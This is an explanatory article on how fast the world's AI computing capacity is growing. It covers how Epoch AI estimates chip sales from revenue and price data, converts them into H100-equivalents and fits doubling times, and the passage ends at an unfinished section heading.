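# How fast the world's AI computing power is growing, and how much of the growth comes from better chips and how much from higher spending

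## What AI compute is and what a doubling time measures

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic inside AI models and installed by the thousand in data centres. The world's supply of compute limits how large a model anyone can train and how many people can use it. Chip designers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so researchers have to infer the total. The most often quoted figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and keeps an open database of chip sales.

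In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that global AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a surge of roughly 6x in 2023. The seven-month figure is an average that includes the surge, so it overstates the pace since 2024.

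### Operations, bits and H100-equivalents

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Running it means multiplying and adding those numbers, and most of the steps do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. General-purpose processors are poor at this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI chips as fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs, but slow and inefficient at others. The examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series.

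The usual measure of a chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. This speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI explains that a format with more bits is more precise but takes more storage and more computing to process. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations a chip can do per second. AI developers have made heavy use of this, moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones. Comparing an old chip at 32 bits with a new one at 8 would therefore combine the gain from a better chip with the gain from less precise arithmetic.

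Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it believes the format is widely used, both for running models and for training them at the major laboratories. Other formats would usually give similar ratios, because most chips speed up proportionally when they use fewer bits per number. However, a chip's speed in real use differs from its specified peak.

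Counting chips would be much worse, because chips differ so much in computing power. In the data behind Epoch AI's January estimate, an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, counts as 0.32 H100e, and a B200, from the later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15. Nvidia sold an estimated 362,000 H20s and 521,000 B200s in the first quarter of 2025, but the H20s provided only 54,000 H100e of computing power, while the B200s provided 1.3 million.

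The growth rate also depends on whether you count chips or H100e. In the same data, the five designers that Epoch AI covers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) sold about 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.70 million in the third quarter of 2025, a rise of 20%. Measured in H100e, their sales went from 1.36 million to 3.89 million, nearly 2.9 times as much. Most of that year's growth came from a shift to more powerful chips, which a chip count doesn't measure.

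Press reports often confuse the number of chips with their computing capacity. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million and expected it to double roughly every nine months, reaching 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI does estimate that designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, but its nine-month doubling applies to the computing capacity added each quarter. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* gives a Stanford University figure of 17.1 million first as a number of GPUs and later, correctly, as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The confusion is easier to fall into because the number of chips and the number of H100e were similar at the time.

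### The stock, the quarterly sales and the single training run

Three different quantities go by the name of compute, and a growth rate for one is not a growth rate for the others.

The first is the compute stock, the combined computing power of all AI chips sold so far. It was more than 15 million H100e when Epoch AI first released its sales data, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The total includes chips that designers have delivered but owners have not yet installed, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have since been retired. Leaving in retired chips has little effect on the total because the stock is growing fast. If a stock grows 2.5x a year for three years, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of it.

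The second quantity is the compute sold in one quarter or one year, which is the amount added to the stock. If sales stayed level from now on, their growth factor (the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year) would fall to 1 at once, but the stock would keep rising. If sales grow by the same factor for many years, the stock ends up growing by that factor too, because it settles at a fixed multiple of the latest year's sales.

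After a slowdown the stock takes time to adjust. Suppose that sales had long been growing 6x a year and then dropped to 2.5x. The stock would grow 3.1x in the first year at the new pace, 2.7x in the second and 2.6x in the third, approaching 2.5x from above. Real sales never followed so tidy a path, but the estimates have the same shape. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the stock tripled while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. A later comparison by Jason Li, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates to November 2026, has the stock growing 2.6x in a year. (Li's main finding was that the same chips' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, so the choice of unit matters as well.)

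Epoch AI fitted the trend line behind its January headline to the H100e sold in each quarter, but the headline referred to total available computing capacity, which could be misread as the stock. The October update explicitly covers new capacity. Both figures are growth rates of sales, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with a growth rate of the stock.

The third quantity is training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model. It is measured in operations rather than operations per second, so the total is the same whether many chips do the work quickly or fewer chips take longer. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them running at that peak would take about 29 days, and 50,000 would take 58. Real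 training runs fall well short of peak speed and need longer.

Longer training runs increase training compute without increasing the capacity of the stock of chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer training. A developer can also use a larger share of its chips to train one model. Training compute can therefore grow at a different rate from the world's supply of AI compute, and it has. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020.

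### The doubling-time formula

A doubling time is another way of writing a growth factor. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after t months it has grown by g raised to the power t/12. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is always 8.318. For the January estimate, ln 3.3 is 1.194, and 8.318 divided by 1.194 is 7.0 months. The other growth factors met so far work out as follows.

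| Quantity | Growth factor per year | ln g | Doubling time (months) | Growth over three years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter, in 2023 | 6x | 1.792 | 4.6 | 216x |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 1.609 | 5.2 | 125x |
| Compute sold per quarter, since 2022 (January 2026 estimate) | 3.3x | 1.194 | 7.0 | 36x |
| Compute stock, over one recent year | 2.6x | 0.956 | 8.7 | 18x |
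| Compute sold per quarter, since 2024 (October 2026 estimate) | 2.5x | 0.916 | 9.1 | 16x |

The last column shows how much the gap between a seven-month and a nine-month doubling time matters over three years. The faster rate multiplies quarterly sales by 36 and the slower one by 16, so a forecast made in January for the end of 2028 would be more than twice as high as one based on the October rate. Only the since-2022 and since-2024 rows describe compute sales that grew at a roughly steady pace for several years. The 216x figure is not a forecast, because the formula turns any growth factor into a doubling time, even if the growth lasted only a year.

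A doubling time also needs a starting date and a scope. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. That figure covers only one chip designer, starts three years earlier and measures a stock, so it does not conflict with the 3.3x figure.

A doubling time of seven months is easy to misread, because at least two other quantities in AI have been reported to double at about that rate. The first measures what models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 (its later measurements show faster doubling). The second is the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre, which Epoch AI finds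 has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That record can jump when one company finishes one building, while the world's total is a sum over all sites. Measured by electrical power instead of computing capacity, the record has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Spending times computing power per dollar

The compute sold in a quarter can grow because buyers spend more money on chips, or because each dollar buys more computing power, or both. In symbols that need no economics:

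compute sold = dollars spent on chips × computing power per dollar

The equation holds by definition. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar, also called price-performance, by dividing the combined computing performance of a quarter's chips by the money spent on them, so multiplying it by that spending gives the combined performance.

In Epoch AI's data, an H100 costs $25,000 and a B200 costs $37,000. A billion dollars therefore buys 40,000 H100s (40,000 H100e) or about 27,000 B200s (about 68,000 H100e). A buyer who switches from H100s to B200s gets 1.7 times the computing power for the same money, even though each chip costs about 50% more. If the buyer also doubles the budget, the computing power goes up 3.4 times. The two factors multiply, so a 70% gain from hardware and a 100% gain from spending produce a 240% gain in total, not 170%.

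The dollars in this equation cover less than the spending figures in the news. Epoch AI counts only the approximate purchase price of the chips, not servers, networking or buildings. For Nvidia and AMD chips, that price is what customers pay. For Google's TPUs, it is what Google has paid suppliers such as Broadcom. This is fair while Google is the only direct customer, but it changes once outside companies buy the chips. So a technology company's total capital expenditure, its spending on data centres and other long-lived assets, can't be used directly as the first term.

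The equation also doesn't explain why either term grew. Cheaper computing may itself lead companies to spend more, in which case better hardware caused some of the growth counted as higher spending.

The two terms also depend differently on the count of chips. If Epoch AI had overcounted every type of chip by 10% but got the prices right, its figures for compute sold and dollars spent would both be 10% too high, and computing power per dollar would be unaffected. Overcounting only one type would change all three figures, because it would alter the mix of chips.

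## Estimating how many AI chips have been sold

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sold, and other chip designers publish less. Epoch AI therefore uses a model that estimates chip sales from financial data where possible and from outside evidence elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics and the New York Times take their counts from this model, so their figures also depend on its assumptions.

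For most chips the calculation is

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × one chip type's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

All three inputs involve some guesswork, and how much depends on the designer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* goes through them one company at a time.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into networking (the cables and switches that connect chips) and compute. Epoch AI starts from compute.

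| Nvidia's fiscal period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (Feb 2022 to Jan 2023) | $15.0B | $11.3B |
| Fiscal 2024 (Feb 2023 to Jan 2024) | $47.5B | $38.9B |
| Fiscal 2025 (Feb 2024 to Jan 2025) | $115.3B | $102.3B |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2026 (Feb to Oct 2025) | $131.4B | $111.0B |

The compute figure for fiscal 2023 is an estimate, because Nvidia gave no explicit networking figure for 2022. Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware.

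The next step is to divide the revenue among chip types. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by chip, but its executives give some figures when they present quarterly results. They said that Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the following quarter. Later in 2025 they said that the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, had reached two-thirds of Blackwell sales. Epoch AI estimates the rest from launch dates and press reports. To simplify, it groups the H200 (an H100 with more memory) with the H100 and the B100 with the B200, and it counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade chip, as zero.

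The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, is a convenient example because it first shipped in February 2024, just as fiscal 2025 began. Epoch AI attributes about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in compute revenue to the H20, or $13.3 billion, in line with China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Press reports put the chip's price between $10,000 and $15,000, and Epoch AI uses a central value of about $12,200. At that price, $13.3 billion corresponds to about 1.1 million chips. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated about 1 million H20s for 2024, worth over $12 billion.

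The two figures are close, but the comparison is a weak test because Epoch AI chose its price range partly from that Reuters report. The range is also wide enough that the same revenue would mean 0.9 million H20s at $15,000 a chip or 1.3 million at $10,000.

The same arithmetic gives a rough count for the H100 and H200. Subtracting the H20's $13.3 billion and Blackwell's $11 billion from the fiscal 2025 total leaves about $78 billion, nearly all of it from these two chips. At Epoch AI's average 2024 price of $28,200, that comes to 2.8 million chips. If the average price were $25,000, it would be 3.1 million.

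Finally, Epoch AI has to convert fiscal quarters into calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so Epoch AI estimates sales from January to March by adding a third of the chips Nvidia sold from November to January to two-thirds of those it sold from February to April. If Nvidia sold 900,000 chips in the earlier fiscal quarter and 1.2 million in the later one, the estimate is 300,000 plus 800,000, or 1.1 million. This method assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls "slightly imperfect". For example, a chip that Nvidia first shipped in April would show up partly in the figures for January to March.

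### Where the prices come from

Price is probably the least reliable input in estimates of Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia reports its revenue and its executives describe the mix of chips sold, but large customers negotiate their prices privately.

For the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), the best evidence comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. He said in late 2025 that Nvidia had made $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, which works out at $25,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gave prices in the low twenty thousands for 2024. However, when Epoch AI added up the revenue it had allocated to Hopper, it got about $126 billion rather than $100 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which Huang would hardly have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 it would be 4.2 million. Epoch AI settled on ranges somewhat above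 most of the price reports:

- $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023
- $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024
- $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025

One justification for the higher prices is that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so its compute revenue includes money for other parts. One cost breakdown puts an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above the price of the chips alone. The effect on the average price is much smaller, because most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of its data-centre revenue, so the extra parts would account for less than 10% of that revenue. The "price" in the model is therefore Nvidia's compute revenue per chip shipped, which can be higher than what a buyer pays for a chip on its own.

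The evidence on Blackwell prices is more scattered. Nvidia mostly sells the B200 as part of the GB200 NVL72, a server rack that holds 72 B200s and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis and the bank HSBC have estimated the price of a rack. Epoch AI estimated what a B200 costs to produce, then worked out a price from Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs.

| Evidence on the B200 | Dollars per chip |
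|---|---|
| Huang's statement in March 2024, chip alone | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Production cost of about $6,400, with a gross margin of 75 to 80% | 25,000 to 32,000 |
| HSBC, rack price divided by 72 | 36,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, rack price divided by 72 | 44,000 to 49,000 |
| Range Epoch AI uses | 33,000 to 42,000 |

Epoch AI describes its final range as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of the range $35,000 to $40,000. For the B300, it adds 10 to 20%, mainly for the extra memory, to get $38,000 to $49,000.

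The model uses a probability distribution for prices, so it produces a median count with a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI, most of these intervals span a factor of about two. In the January 2026 data, for example, Epoch AI lists 215,200 A100s for the third quarter of 2022, with an interval from about 166,000 to 279,000. Epoch AI leaves the counts unrounded only so that they add up more accurately.

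In the same data, an H100 sold in 2022 is valued at $25,000, below the $27,000 to $35,000 that the method gives for that year. The published spending figures therefore don't add up exactly to the revenue used to estimate the counts.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

Epoch AI can also test the model against Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell figure is 3 million by the usual count.

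| Shipped through October 2025, outside China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The combined count is almost exactly right, partly because the two errors cancel. They offset each other less when measured in computing power, because each Blackwell chip counts for more. If every Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the figure for the B200, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e, 7% below the 11.5 million calculated from Nvidia's numbers.

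Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, but it is a poor explanation for the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million chips would contain about 5 million pieces of silicon and Huang said 6 million. Epoch AI also notes that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round a sales figure down than up.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much of the revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. That would explain the direction of both errors, but not their size. Moving about $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to 4 million but raise the Blackwell count only to about 2.8 million at Epoch AI's prices. Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were fairly specific, which limits how wrong the allocation can be.

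If the model's Blackwell prices are too high, that would explain the rest, or all of it. Dividing the model's Blackwell revenue of roughly $100 billion by 3 million chips gives an average price of about $33,000, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and below its range for the B300. The average could be that low if customers bought many standalone B200s and B300s, which cost a little less than the rack versions, or many B100s, which are cheaper and less powerful. If B100s are the reason, correcting the count would add less computing power than the 2.5 figure suggests.

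The Hopper comparison is a weak test of the method because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices in light of Huang's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that made the Nvidia model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it raised the count of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so the team revised its price assumptions upwards, and the total ended up almost where it had been. That was a reasonable use of the best evidence available, but it means that agreement with Huang's figure can't also confirm the prices. The 15% gap for Blackwell is a better guide to how far the method misses without such an adjustment, and it is fairly small for a count inferred from revenue and press reports.

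### Google's chips, through Broadcom's accounts

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Google doesn't sell TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs or disclose how many it has, but Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI therefore treats Google's payments to Broadcom much as it treats Nvidia's sales.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that roughly 65 to 70% of such revenue came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking, which leaves $8 billion to $8.5 billion for custom chips. Meta, the main customer besides Google, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, and subtracting this leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same steps give about $13 billion of custom chip revenue for 2025, around $12 billion of it from Google.

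No one publishes a price for a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the components: the processor itself, its memory, the advanced packaging that joins them, and the circuit board, power parts and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, using

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, which gives prices from $10,000 to about $14,300. For the TPU v7, Epoch AI estimates a production cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a median price of $12,000. Two outside estimates, $12,000 and $13,000, are close to this median. A third is only $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue than a price of $12,000.

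The mix of TPU models is even harder to estimate. TPU models differ enormously in computing power, and Google and the press publish little about how many of each Broadcom makes, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, after such conversations, it revised its estimates to assume that production switches more quickly from one model to the next. That change, together with slightly lower assumed margins, raised its estimate of the total computing power of all TPUs by 36%, while the estimated number of TPUs rose only 5% and their total cost only 3%.

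Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to interpret. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*, an analysis in a Japanese business magazine, puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion for May to July 2026, of which 73% came from custom chips. Custom chips therefore brought in about $12.2 billion in one quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Broadcom now has six customers for custom chips, and the AI developer Anthropic, which also uses TPUs, has overtaken Google as the largest, so subtracting one known customer from the total no longer isolates Google's spending. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next TPU, the 8i, in the same quarter, so the model also needs a cost and a share for that chip.

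### Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

At first, no revenue figure or unit count was available for Amazon's chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) therefore based its first estimate on two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic. The team used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that the sites held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in total, and guessed that this was about half of all the Trainium2 chips in existence. That gave an estimate of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

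In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", well below the range Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI replaced its estimate with Amazon's figure, which removed about 1.1 million chips from its total. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e, that is about 0.7 million H100e, or about 5% of the 15 million H100e in the original release.

Both parts of the inference were inaccurate. Epoch AI later estimated that the two sites had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, not 1.3 million, and by Amazon's count that is nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, not half. The revised data-centre method gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure now falls just inside that range. It is still unclear whether "landed" means delivered or already running.

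Amazon's total also doesn't show when the chips arrived. Epoch AI spreads them over time using a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production, assigning about 300,000 to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half. The timing affects the estimated growth rate even if the total is exact. Epoch AI leaves out Amazon's newer chip, the Trainium3, for lack of information.

AMD sells AI chips called Instinct, but it reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. AMD has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that its main Instinct product passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For the other quarters, Epoch AI estimates Instinct's share of AMD's data-centre revenue. Its estimates rise from about 30% at the start of 2024 to 47% at the end, then fall in early 2025, when US export controls blocked sales to China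 and a new model sold poorly. The MI300X, the main model in 2024, sold for $10,000 to $15,000 depending on the customer, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000. If all of the $5 billion had come from that model, AMD would have sold 330,000 to 500,000 chips.

For Huawei, whose Ascend chips lead the Chinese market among domestic designs, Epoch AI doesn't use a revenue model at all. It compares other analysts' counts and chooses among them. For 2024 most analysts put the older 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 units. For 2025 they disagree badly:

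| Source | Older chip (910B) | Newer chip (910C) |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | about 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in all | included in the 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | about 200,000 | about 600,000 |

Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis, whose account is much more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's counts come to only about 390,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rates. The interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the chips' specifications, with some about the counts, but it leaves out the possibility that SemiAnalysis is wrong about the mix.

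A later count from the market research firm IDC gives the higher totals some support. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, IDC puts Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators in China at more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Those figures are consistent with a total of around 800,000 for 2025 but not with the Commerce Department's 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China.

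Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is unusual in publishing unit numbers. It reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025 in its annual report. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, leaving 110,000 units of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. To find the price of the small chips, which it needs for this subtraction, Epoch AI assumes that the gap between the units Cambricon sold and produced in 2024 consists entirely of small chips, although some of it could be older stock. The subtraction is only 6% of the total, so an error in it would change the estimate little. Epoch AI uses 0.26 H100e for the chip's computing power, which is less certain than the count.

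Epoch AI ranks its Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and its Amazon estimates as the least, because the Amazon estimates rest on indirect evidence. Since Amazon's announcement, this is no longer true of the Trainium2 total, but it is still true of the quarterly figures and the estimates for Amazon's other chips. On the evidence so far, it would be fairer to rank the totals as in this table, from most to least reliable.

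| Designer | What the count starts from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue | Average prices, especially for Blackwell |
| Amazon | The company's count of Trainium2 chips | Timing, and other Trainium models |
| Cambricon | The company's count of all chips sold | Computing power per chip |
| AMD | One annual revenue figure and analysts' prices | Revenue after 2024 |
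| Google | Broadcom's revenue and a modelled price | Mix of TPU models |
| Huawei | Other analysts' counts | The analysts disagree widely |

AMD and Google could reasonably be ranked in either order. An error in Google's figure would distort the world total far more than an error in AMD's, because Google supplies much more of the world's compute.

### The total and who supplied it

Epoch AI published its first total, the 15 million H100e, on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total has since grown with new sales and revised inputs. Epoch AI now estimates that the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million that year. Adding Cambricon to the original five designers made almost no difference to the total.

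Stanford University found that Nvidia provides over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Business Today. Together with the designer estimates above, this gives an approximate breakdown of those 20 million.

| Designer | Compute sold through 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | more than 12 million | more than 60% |
| Google and AMD | up to about 6 million | up to about 30% |
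| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 0.9 million | 5% |
| Huawei (2024 and 2025) | 0.7 million | 4% |
| Cambricon (2024 and 2025) | 0.04 million | 0.2% |

The figure for Google and AMD is what remains after the others, and most of it belongs to Google.

Epoch AI's totals leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi series and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI believes everything it omits comes to less than 10% of the world's stock. Meta has said it deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most of them probably have only a small fraction of an H100's power. In China the omissions could be growing. According to IDC figures reported by The Standard, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head accounted for 7% of the accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026, compared with 5% for Cambricon, which Epoch AI does count.

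The most recent figure for a single designer is for Nvidia, whose total sales rose from 0.32 million H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 18.3 million in the second quarter of 2026. The figures come from a Bloomberg Economics analysis of Epoch AI's estimates, cited in Business Today's *Nvidia after Jensen Huang*. Nvidia's 2026 total is larger than the January release's total for the whole world.

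The world's stock of AI chips in mid-2026 was probably about 28 million H100e, with Nvidia's share at about 65%. The Russian technology site ixbt, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate that Blackwell chips made up about half of the stock's peak computing power by then. At least 4.3 million of Nvidia's 18.3 million H100e came from Hopper chips, which leaves at most 14 million for Blackwell. If that is half of the stock, the total was at most about 28 million. The total at the end of 2025 was 20 million, and adding two quarters of sales at the third-quarter 2025 rate of 3.9 million, which is surely too low, already brings it to nearly 28 million. Both calculations use rounded inputs, and the true figure could easily be a few million higher or lower.

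Google's chips have been gaining quickly since then. Josh You and Venkat Somala estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. The computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, because the average TPU also became more powerful, going from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. If total AI chip sales grew 2.5x from 3.9 million H100e a year earlier, in line with the recent trend, they would have been near 10 million H100e that quarter, with TPUs making up about a fifth.

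## From quarterly sales to a doubling time

Adding up the estimates for every type of chip gives the compute sold in each quarter. In Epoch AI's data from January 2026, the series looks like this, in thousands of H100e:

| Quarter | All designers covered | Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | 71 |
| Q3 2022 | 74 | 74 |
| Q4 2022 | 91 | 77 |
| Q1 2023 | 117 | 92 |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | 212 |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | 343 |
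| Q4 2023 | 534 | 450 |
| Q1 2024 | 925 | 571 |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | 682 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | 832 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | 1,238 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,718 | 1,699 |
| Q2 2025 | 3,047 | 1,897 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | 2,373 |

The table leaves out the first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025 because the data cover only part of each. The data include Google from late 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from the start of 2024.

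### Fitting a line to the logarithms

If sales grew by the same factor every quarter, their logarithms would rise by the same amount every quarter and lie on a straight line. Real sales only come close to one. Epoch AI therefore uses linear regression, which finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points:

ln(compute sold) = a + b × t

Here t is the quarter number, a is the line's intercept and b is its slope. A year has four quarters, so the annual growth factor is e raised to the power 4b. For the fourteen quarters of all designers' sales in the table, b is 0.341 and 4b is 1.365, which gives growth of 3.9x a year and a doubling time of 6.1 months.

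A constant percentage error in the counts doesn't affect this result. If every quarter's figure were 20% too high, the whole line would move up, but its slope would stay the same. A percentage error that grows or shrinks over time would change the slope.

The interval around the growth rate comes from the standard error of the slope:

standard error of b = s ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the quarters from their midpoint)

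where s is the typical vertical distance between the points and the line. In this example s is 0.217, so a typical quarter is about 20 to 25% away from the line. The square root is 15.1, which makes the standard error 0.0144 per quarter, or 0.057 per year. For a 90% interval with fourteen points, the standard error has to be multiplied by 1.78. That gives 1.365 plus or minus 0.102, or growth of between 3.5x and 4.3x a year.

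The formula assumes that the points scatter randomly around the line, but these points do not. Sales are below the line from the third quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, above it for the next eight quarters and below it again for the last two. A run of eight quarters on one side suggests that the growth rate changed, so the calculated interval is too narrow. The line also ends about 30% above actual sales in the third quarter of 2025, so it is a poor starting point for a forecast.

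### The January 2026 estimate

Epoch AI reported growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The ends of that interval correspond to doubling times of 8.4 and 5.9 months, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 to 8 months, with a central estimate of 7.

Fitting the line to quarterly sales was better than fitting it to the running total, because the data begin in 2022 and leave out every chip sold earlier. A running total that starts from zero grows very fast at first, even if sales stay flat. Between the end of 2022 and September 2025, the total in this dataset grew 4.4x a year, much faster than the published rate.

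The table above gives 3.9x, not the published 3.3x. The published figure may be lower because it includes the unfinished fourth quarter of 2025, for which the dataset contains only 1.5 million H100e. Points at the ends of a line affect its slope the most, so a last point that is far too low pulls the estimate down. Putting both partial quarters back in gives 3.4x, with an interval of 2.9x to 4.0x, close to the published result. However, Epoch AI doesn't state which quarters it used, and the table dates from late January, after the estimate first appeared, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

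New designers enter the data partway through the series, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Epoch AI does not correct for the missing data because the designers added in 2024 accounted for less than 10% of production as of the first quarter of that year. That is correct for cumulative production, of which they made up 9%, but they supplied 25% of the compute sold in that quarter, and the line is fitted to quarterly sales. Some of the jump from 534,000 to 925,000 H100e at the start of 2024 therefore reflects wider coverage rather than growth.

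Nvidia's column avoids this problem, since it covers the same company throughout. Here is how the estimate changes with the starting quarter when every fit ends in the third quarter of 2025:

| First quarter in the fit | All designers covered | Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 3.9x | 3.3x |
| Q4 2022 | 4.0x | 3.4x |
| Q3 2023 | 3.1x | 2.7x |
| Q1 2024 | 2.7x | 2.7x |

Sales by the missing designers before 2024 were small but not zero, so the growth rate for all designers since 2022 was probably between 3.3x, the published figure, and 3.9x. The published figure's interval covers that whole range. From 2024 onwards, the data cover the same designers throughout, and the two columns agree.

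### Why the 2023 surge matters so much

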